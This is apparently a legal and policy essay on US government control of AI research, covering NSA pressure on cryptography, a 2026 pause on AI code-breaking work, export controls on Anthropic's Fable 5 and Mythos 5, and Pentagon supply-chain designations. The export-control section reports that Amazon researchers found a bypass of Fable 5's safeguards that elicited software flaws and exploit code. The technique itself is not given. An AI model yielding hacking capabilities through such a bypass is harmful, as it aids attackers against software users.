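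The letter still led Martin Hellman of Stanford to change his plans for a conference that October. Two students were going to present papers, but after talking to the university's lawyers he presented them himself, because a professor could better withstand a prosecution. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring a licence under the arms export rules to publish privately developed cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

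The NSA also used secrecy orders. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device, and another on Carl Nicolai, who had designed a voice scrambler for radios with three partners. Davida had public funding from the National Science Foundation, while Nicolai and his partners had paid for their own work. Both men protested publicly. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October, so no court ruled in either case on whether such orders are constitutional. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported that nobody appeared to have yet brought a First Amendment challenge to an order on a private inventor.

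The NSA also tried funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his proposed research. Adleman objected because he feared the agency would control what he could publish, and the foundation eventually funded the work itself. An academic with no other source of money would have found the NSA's offer harder to refuse.

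In February 1981 a study group of academics, with NSA participation, recommended voluntary review. Authors would send drafts to the NSA, which could ask for changes, and an advisory committee could consider disagreements. Authors would still decide whether to publish. Davida was the only member to dissent.

Companies had more reason to cooperate than academics did. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, after the NSA objected to publication. But the NSA's influence over Xerox did not extend to everyone who had the draft, and one reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

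The dispute over export rules reached court in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written Snuffle, a method for building an encryption system from a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence to export it as a munition, and he sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens, because it gave officials too much discretion and did not provide for prompt court review. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one. The court withdrew that opinion in September so that more judges could rehear the case,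 and in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on published source code. The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government indicated it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

*Bernstein* therefore protects researchers less than its reputation suggests. The withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, and it covered only source code that cryptographers used to communicate ideas. In 2000, another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but added that judges must also consider what the code does.

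### The NSA's request in 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The next day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, added that Google had paused too. Its two anonymous sources said Google had almost stopped this research in November, and one said Anthropic had paused in October.

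VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked for the pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He writes that the labs had told the government they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

The companies describe their actions differently. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI do not mention a pause or a request for one. They say researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and promptly reported them to the government. The companies then restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They were also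 strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Both accounts can be true, because a company can restrict its findings and also stop looking for more. But the statement hints at disagreement with the NSA. It defends testing models' cryptographic abilities before release because early discovery gives defenders time to act. It also endorses the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Outsiders can't easily tell when any pause began, because the companies are withholding the exact timelines of their discoveries.

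OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more willing to defer. On a 6 December podcast, he called code-breaking research "a little bit of special case" and thought the government was right to decide how companies do it and who sees the results.

The NSA is considering further restrictions, according to Geo News. Its draft rules would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would limit what commercial users can do to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency might also require that it see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

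Under the voluntary scheme of 1981, the NSA read finished papers while their authors could keep working, whereas a pause stops the research itself. A clearance rule could also force companies to take foreign researchers off the work. One of the anonymous sources noted that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. Reuters' other anonymous source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could use up most of the American lead in this field. The better reason for a pause is probably that it might stop someone from stealing a working attack before banks and governments have replaced their encryption.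 That reason gets weaker once they have replaced it.

### Research under a government contract

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules on classification. Officials may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. Eligible subjects include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security.

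Work done for a government customer easily meets the ownership test. If the Pentagon paid an AI developer to find weaknesses in foreign encryption, the Pentagon could classify the results, require clearances for everyone involved and inspect the company's security. A contract can also require the company to get approval before publishing unclassified results. If a developer trained a copy of its model on classified documents, officials would have good grounds to classify the new weights, because the weights might reveal the documents' contents. The classification would not cover the developer's original model.

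The constitutional objection is also weaker because the company and its staff have agreed to the restrictions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. He had published a book without permission, and the government took his profits even though it did not claim the book contained classified information.

A frontier developer may have trouble keeping its government work separate from its private work. Suppose the NSA told cleared Anthropic researchers which of their discoveries worked against a foreign system. The researchers could not reveal that information, and they might struggle to show that their later private work did not depend on it. A rule requiring clearances for cryptography could therefore bring more private research under government secrecy over time, even if officials never claimed to own it.

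### Could the government classify private AI research?

If a developer pays for its own research and uses no classified information, the 2009 order gives officials little basis for classifying the results. Government "control" under the order means an agency's authority to regulate access to information that it originated, so officials don't gain control of a company's discovery just by deciding that it is dangerous. If Anthropic sent the NSA a report on a weakness, the agency could classify its own analysis of the report, but Anthropic would still have a strong argument that its original findings were not classified.

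A president could rewrite the order to cover privately owned research. But the order mainly governs how officials handle government information, and the president would need a statute, not just a new definition, to gain power over people who have never had a clearance or a government contract.

The Atomic Energy Act would provide a legal basis for secrecy in a narrow part of AI research. If a model worked out a new warhead design, the government could argue that the output was restricted data as soon as the model produced it. It could even argue that weights from which users could extract such a design count as data "concerning" atomic weapons. That would stretch the act a long way, and the act's definition of restricted data clearly does not cover a general method for training better models.

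The government's best statute for restricting code-breaking research is probably 18 U.S.C. 798, part of the espionage laws. Under it, revealing classified information about any code or cipher "of the United States or any foreign government" is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Information counts as classified if a government agency has specifically designated it for restricted distribution on national security grounds, even if the government does not own it. Since federal agencies use many of the same encryption methods as everyone else, the NSA could try to designate a company's discovery of a weakness in one of those methods as classified.

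The company would answer that Congress wrote section 798 to protect the government's own secrets, and that an agency can't turn a private mathematical result into a crime by labelling it classified. The company has the better argument, although the section's literal wording supports the government more here than it would for most AI research. Even if the government won, the section punishes disclosure and harmful use, so the company could lawfully continue the research in secret.

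Secrecy orders restrict disclosure of patentable inventions, and export controls restrict who may receive unpublished technology, but neither gives officials a general power to make a privately funded lab stop running experiments. The government could use the DPA to fill much of a developer's computing capacity with defence orders, which might crowd out other research, but the rules forbid ordering more than it needs. Officials therefore had no clear power to compel the pause that the companies chose to make.

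### The constitutional objections

Congress could fill the gap with a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher treat as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. They expect courts to see such a law as a prior restraint on publication, which US courts presume unconstitutional. To justify it, the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat, a test from a separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case.

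A working attack on the encryption that protects banks might pass that test. A more efficient training method probably would not, because any disaster would depend on many later steps by other people. Supporters of classification would reply that secrecy comes too late once the danger is immediate. Physicists in 1940, for example, withheld their graphite results years before anyone could build a bomb. Supporters who argue this way have a good policy case for acting early, but they also concede that the harm is not immediate.

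The government could try to avoid the test by arguing that AI research is not fully protected speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms but not model weights, because engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms, while the weights are instructions to a machine. On this view, an order not to release the weights would be easier to defend than an order not to publish a paper explaining how the company trained them. Courts may also give less protection to commercial research than to academic research.

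The government could defend an order to stop an experiment by arguing that running a model on thousands of chips to attack a cipher is conduct, not speech, like the laboratory work with dangerous pathogens that it already regulates. A developer would reply that the experiment consists entirely of mathematical reasoning, and that stopping it leaves the company with nothing to publish. The government would have a reasonable chance of winning if the rule limited large computing runs and left people free to discuss their ideas, but very little chance if the rule also barred a mathematician without clearance from working on the problem with pen and paper.

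Congress would also have to define which AI research counts as secret. In 1946 the government owned nearly all of the country's nuclear weapons research, so it knew roughly what the new category would cover. AI researchers have published their methods for decades, and many of them work abroad. A broad definition would restrict ideas that are already in textbooks, while a narrow one could miss important new discoveries. If a foreign lab or an independent researcher published the same result, an American court would have little reason to keep enforcing an order against the company that found it first.

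## Export controls applied to a developer's own models

Secrecy law gives the US government little power over private AI research, but export controls let it decide who may receive a privately developed technology without classifying it. Until 2026, the government used export controls on AI almost entirely to restrict chips. In June 2026, it applied them to two of Anthropic's models. The controls covered even people who only typed questions into the models.

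### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exporting civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. With some exceptions, an item is "subject to" these regulations if it is in the United States or of American origin. An item can be a physical product, software or "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

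Most items subject to the regulations can leave the country without a licence, which is the bureau's permission for a particular transaction. An exporter needs a licence if the item is on a control list for the destination. The exporter may also need one because of who will receive the item or what they will do with it, even if the item is unlisted.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Green-card holders and recognised refugees are not foreign persons, so the category is narrower than "foreign nationals", Anthropic's term for the people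 the June letter covered.

The bureau normally changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for stated items. The letter takes effect at once. According to Just Security, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public rule.

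### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and anyone could buy access. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

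On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. Anthropic left them running, and Lutnick's letter arrived late that afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports. By 10 p.m. the company had switched both models off for everyone.

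On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic, without a licence, provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, and to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Fable 5 remained subject to the first letter. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

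Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a post on X that Miller quotes, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and announced no conditions. But by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

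The same day, Anthropic publicly committed to giving officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also said it would tell the government about significant safeguard bypasses and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

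Commerce could keep Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic built a new classifier, though it had no obvious power to order one. An order about who could use the model therefore led to a change in its safeguards.

### The government's security case

Officials were worried about Mythos before Fable 5 existed. Anthropic had been sharing an earlier version with selected companies since April, because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the June launch.

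Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, adds that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Such a group could use the model to look for flaws in American software. It could also use distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers to a huge number of questions.

The bypass made these worries more urgent because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and only the safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the general public. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's view that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave full access to those abilities. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a repost of Politico's account,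 says officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. On this account, the government issued the export order as a last resort because the company would not act on a serious warning.

Anthropic disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. According to Anthropic, the technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report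 to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending software.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on this bypass. Chinese intelligence would gain little from Fable 5 if a Chinese model could do the same work, and the government has not published an evaluation showing otherwise. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's risk assessment, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

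The government's better argument is that an official who waits for a universal bypass, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, may act only after attackers have it. Anthropic accepted in its 12 June statement that someone would probably find one eventually. Possible Chinese access would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never on general sale. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the bypass and the export controls.

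### Two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited one section of the 2018 act and one section of the regulations.

The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), requires the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (text from FindLaw). Under subsection (a), the president leads a process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period.

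Kessler testified that the June letter did not go through interagency review and did not need to. That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but Section 4817 provides for them only after the interagency process has identified the technology. Within a week, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about this gap in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The government could answer that interim controls would be useless if they had to wait for public comments. But "interim" can also refer to the time between identifying a technology and finishing the detailed rule, which fits the text better.

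The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, does not depend on that process. It lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. This is the government's stronger ground, but the government still has to show that the regulations cover the models, that using them is an export, and that the risk justifies a rule that applies to every foreigner.

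### Is a model "technology"?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says model weights fit the export control regulations more cleanly than any other part of a model, because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, but section 744.22 can still apply to weights, because an item can be subject to the regulations without being on the list.

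The June letter covered "the model", not just its weights, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a first. The law firm adds that technology has to be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and that the letter did not identify that item. The government could have named hacking tools, some of which the regulations already control.

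Rozenshtein suggests instead that if Fable 5 tells a user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself may be technology, which the user has clearly received. This theory would support an order to block dangerous answers, but it is a poor basis for banning harmless requests, such as summarising a contract, unless the government can show that Anthropic's filters do not work.

Anthropic also had a possible defence in section 734.7, which exempts published software and technology. The defence is weak if customers receive only answers, since Anthropic has never published the weights. But if the government argues that giving someone access to a model transfers the model to them, it strengthens the defence, at least for Fable 5, because Anthropic had already given the public access to it for three days.

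### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on servers under Anthropic's control. The user sends text and receives text.

The bureau had advised companies on similar services three times. In 2009 it concluded that the regulations did not cover the service of renting out computing power through the cloud (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). In January 2011 it advised that a cloud company does not make a deemed export of its customers' files by letting foreign staff maintain the servers. In November 2014, according to DeButts (2014), it confirmed that letting customers run software in the cloud without downloading it does not export the software to them. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026 and that companies have relied on them widely.

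The opinions do not settle the matter, because they concern ordinary software and an agency can change its interpretation. The 2011 opinion even helps the government where foreign staff are concerned. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that, under the opinion, these staff may still need a licence to see controlled technology other than customers' files. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with model weights is in much the same position.

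For foreigners inside the United States, the government also has to show a "release" of the technology. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Harvard Law Review essay expects the government to reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It argues that a chat with Fable 5 should likewise not count as a release of Fable 5 just because distillation is possible.

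The government's theory is more plausible for a foreign lab caught sending millions of carefully chosen questions than for an ordinary customer, but the June letter did not distinguish between them.

### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers six named countries (Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela) and two groups of heavily restricted states, which include Iran and North Korea. It defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

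Lutnick's letter covered even users such as a nurse in Portugal. The government would defend this breadth by pointing to the word "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer who wants Fable 5 would hide his identity and location, perhaps by using an account in Lisbon or paying someone there to ask the questions, and a licence requirement limited to China would miss him. This is a serious argument, and the section does cover military-intelligence users "wherever located".

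Still, the section refers to "specific exports", and a letter covering every foreign person does not identify a specific export. The diversion argument would also justify restricting Americans, because the officer could pay one of them instead. It is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the government could have asked to check their names, employment records and activity on company systems. Mayer Brown accepts that there is a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement that applies regardless of country or use.

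The law supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Commerce could probably require a licence for sending weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff, and it had a reasonable case for blocking users with links to the listed countries. Its authority over ordinary foreign customers was doubtful at best. Charlie Bullock, who also analysed the Pentagon's DPA threat, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

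### A lawsuit and a bill

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, has developers who are Canadians working from Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to request an immediate block while the case continued, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

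Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to contest federal agency actions. A challenger therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win just by showing that an order was unreasonable or badly explained.

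Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and no ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have followed. The government would have a good argument that the case is moot, since there is no longer an order to set aside. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue another order. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the government will have used a doubtful power for 18 days without a court deciding whether it exists.

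Congress may also grant this power through the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 act to let Commerce control remote access to American goods, software or technology. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that Commerce would first have to determine that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from using the cloud to rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy, but the wording would also fit AI models.

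The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, the month before. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the House bill as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. As of 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

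The bill weakens the government's reading of existing law, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already has. But courts treat bills that have not been enacted as weak evidence, since members may vote for a bill to remove doubt. If the bill passed and officials made the required finding about risk, an order to an AI developer would be much harder to challenge.

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

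Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An IP address gives a rough location but doesn't show whether a student in Boston is French or American. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

The penalties made it risky to guess which users were foreign. A wilful violation of the 2018 act can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties do not require intent, and their maximum was set at $300,000 per violation, which the government raises with inflation. If Anthropic had tried to keep Americans online and let in 10,000 foreigners by mistake, its civil exposure could have reached $3 billion. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so 10,000 mistakes would have been a very low error rate.

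Export law does not give Commerce a general power to stop an American company from selling to Americans. Officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down, and it had not. A few hours later, the export letter led to their removal. The government could truthfully describe the order as a restriction on foreigners, even though every American customer lost access.

A developer can prepare for another such letter by checking its users' nationality in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells companies to consider whether they need such controls. These checks would protect the developer's American revenue, but they would also make such an order easier for the government to issue. Much of the pressure to end the June restrictions came from American businesses and security experts who had lost access. If nationality checks had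 been in place, those Americans would have kept access, and foreign customers would have had fewer allies in Washington.

Other developers have reason to avoid a letter like Anthropic's, even if they think it would be unlawful. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the House hearing that his bureau can restrict the models of companies that skip the voluntary testing in the president's June executive order.

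### Foreign researchers

Even if a lab checks passports, export controls can still bar its own foreign researchers from using its models. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign staff could not lawfully use the company's best models, which Axios reports many of its foreign-born workers need for their jobs. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the people who would have to fix the weakness that worried the government.

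A narrower order covering only the weights would not affect customers, and almost all of its effect would be on these employees. It would also be the easiest kind of order to defend in court. Anthropic could apply for licences for the employees, but under section 744.22 the bureau reviews applications with a "presumption of denial". Transferring a researcher to a London office would not help, because sending the weights there would be an ordinary export.

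The company could instead reserve its newest models for citizens and green-card holders. Applicants born in India can wait more than a decade for a green card, so some senior researchers would lack access for much of their careers. Managers would have to divide teams by immigration status, and a foreign researcher who studies how models misbehave might only get to examine older models. Rozenshtein expects lasting controls of this kind to make it very difficult for American labs to recruit abroad.

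Outside testers can lose access in the same way. The June order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, while it was evaluating the two models.

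## Blacklisting: the supply-chain-risk designations of Anthropic

Before the June export order, the US government had pressured Anthropic by telling others not to do business with it. The Pentagon itself was a small customer, as its $200 million contract, spread over two years, came to at most about 0.15% of Anthropic's current annualised revenue.

An exclusion harms Anthropic much more if it also applies to the Pentagon's contractors. An aircraft maker that uses Claude to write software would then have to choose between Claude and its Air Force contracts, and it would almost certainly keep the contracts. Other customers may leave because they hope to win defence work later, or because they don't want a supplier that the government has called dangerous. The government can then wait until Anthropic decides that its usage restrictions cost it too much business, without ordering the company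 to do anything.

### From 27 February to 4 March

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on Thursday 26 February 2026, before Hegseth's deadline of 5 p.m. the next day. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) reprints the two social media posts that followed.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Among agencies with no defence role, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

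A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On that wording, a company that sold boots to the Army could not use Claude in its accounts department. Lin calls this a secondary boycott, which puts pressure on a target through those who deal with it. Hegseth still expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

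Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The designations kept Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but contractors could still use it elsewhere. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Jones Walker describes section 3252 as the narrower one, written for the Pentagon, while section 4713 applies across federal procurement.

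| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
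| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| What officials can exclude | The supplier's products from national security systems | The supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for that agency's work |
| Court of review | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days of notice |

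Congress passed the older law because it feared that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Such saboteurs would rarely ask for a hearing, so the law relies on internal checks instead. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence.

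Nobody had publicly used section 3252 against a company before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that this risk grew when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those set by law and asked for a role in approving operations. He said it grew again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press and its leaders questioned how the military had used Claude during active operations.

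Parts of this support a serious concern about needing a supplier's approval during combat. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack may not have time for that call. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude that one of its executives had questioned, but the episode showed that the company and the Pentagon could disagree about the contract while troops were fighting.

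Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military faces "operational uncertainty" when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. An early Lawfare analysis accepted that Claude raised real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but argued that the government's response had serious legal problems.

This argument mainly supports finding another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many to choose from, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Government lawyers replied that ordinary contracting powers would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred suppliers. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial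 products, and Claude might count as one, so the rules may not cover it. The Pentagon could still have tried to solve this by writing a ban on Claude into the contracts it was worried about.

The government offered no evidence for Michael's most alarming claim, that Anthropic could access a model running on Pentagon systems. Its lawyers instead cited the risk of hidden changes in a future version.

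### Judge Lin's judgment

On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the two posts and the section 3252 designation. Judge Lin blocked all three on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on all but one of its main claims.

She first found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without commenting publicly.

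Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years, had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and Michael listed its public statements among his reasons. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be unusual if he expected Anthropic to sabotage the Pentagon's weapons.

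She also relied on a court filing in which the government claimed to fear hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She read this as conceding that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected Anthropic. That seems a harsh reading of an argument lawyers made months later, but her other evidence is strong without it.

Courts give the government more freedom to respond to the speech of its own contractors than to that of the general public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a customer can end a contract but only a sovereign can tell private companies not to trade with each other. She wrote that the government would lose even if it did apply. She also wrote that, when she asked at the hearing whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

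Her second finding concerned due process, the Fifth Amendment's requirement of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. The label damaged Anthropic's reputation, and the bans took away its right to compete for government work. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a company called Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company" without proper notice. Unless the matter is urgent, officials must give a company their unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before labeling it. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing. With notice, it could have told the Pentagon that it had no way to switch off a deployed model.

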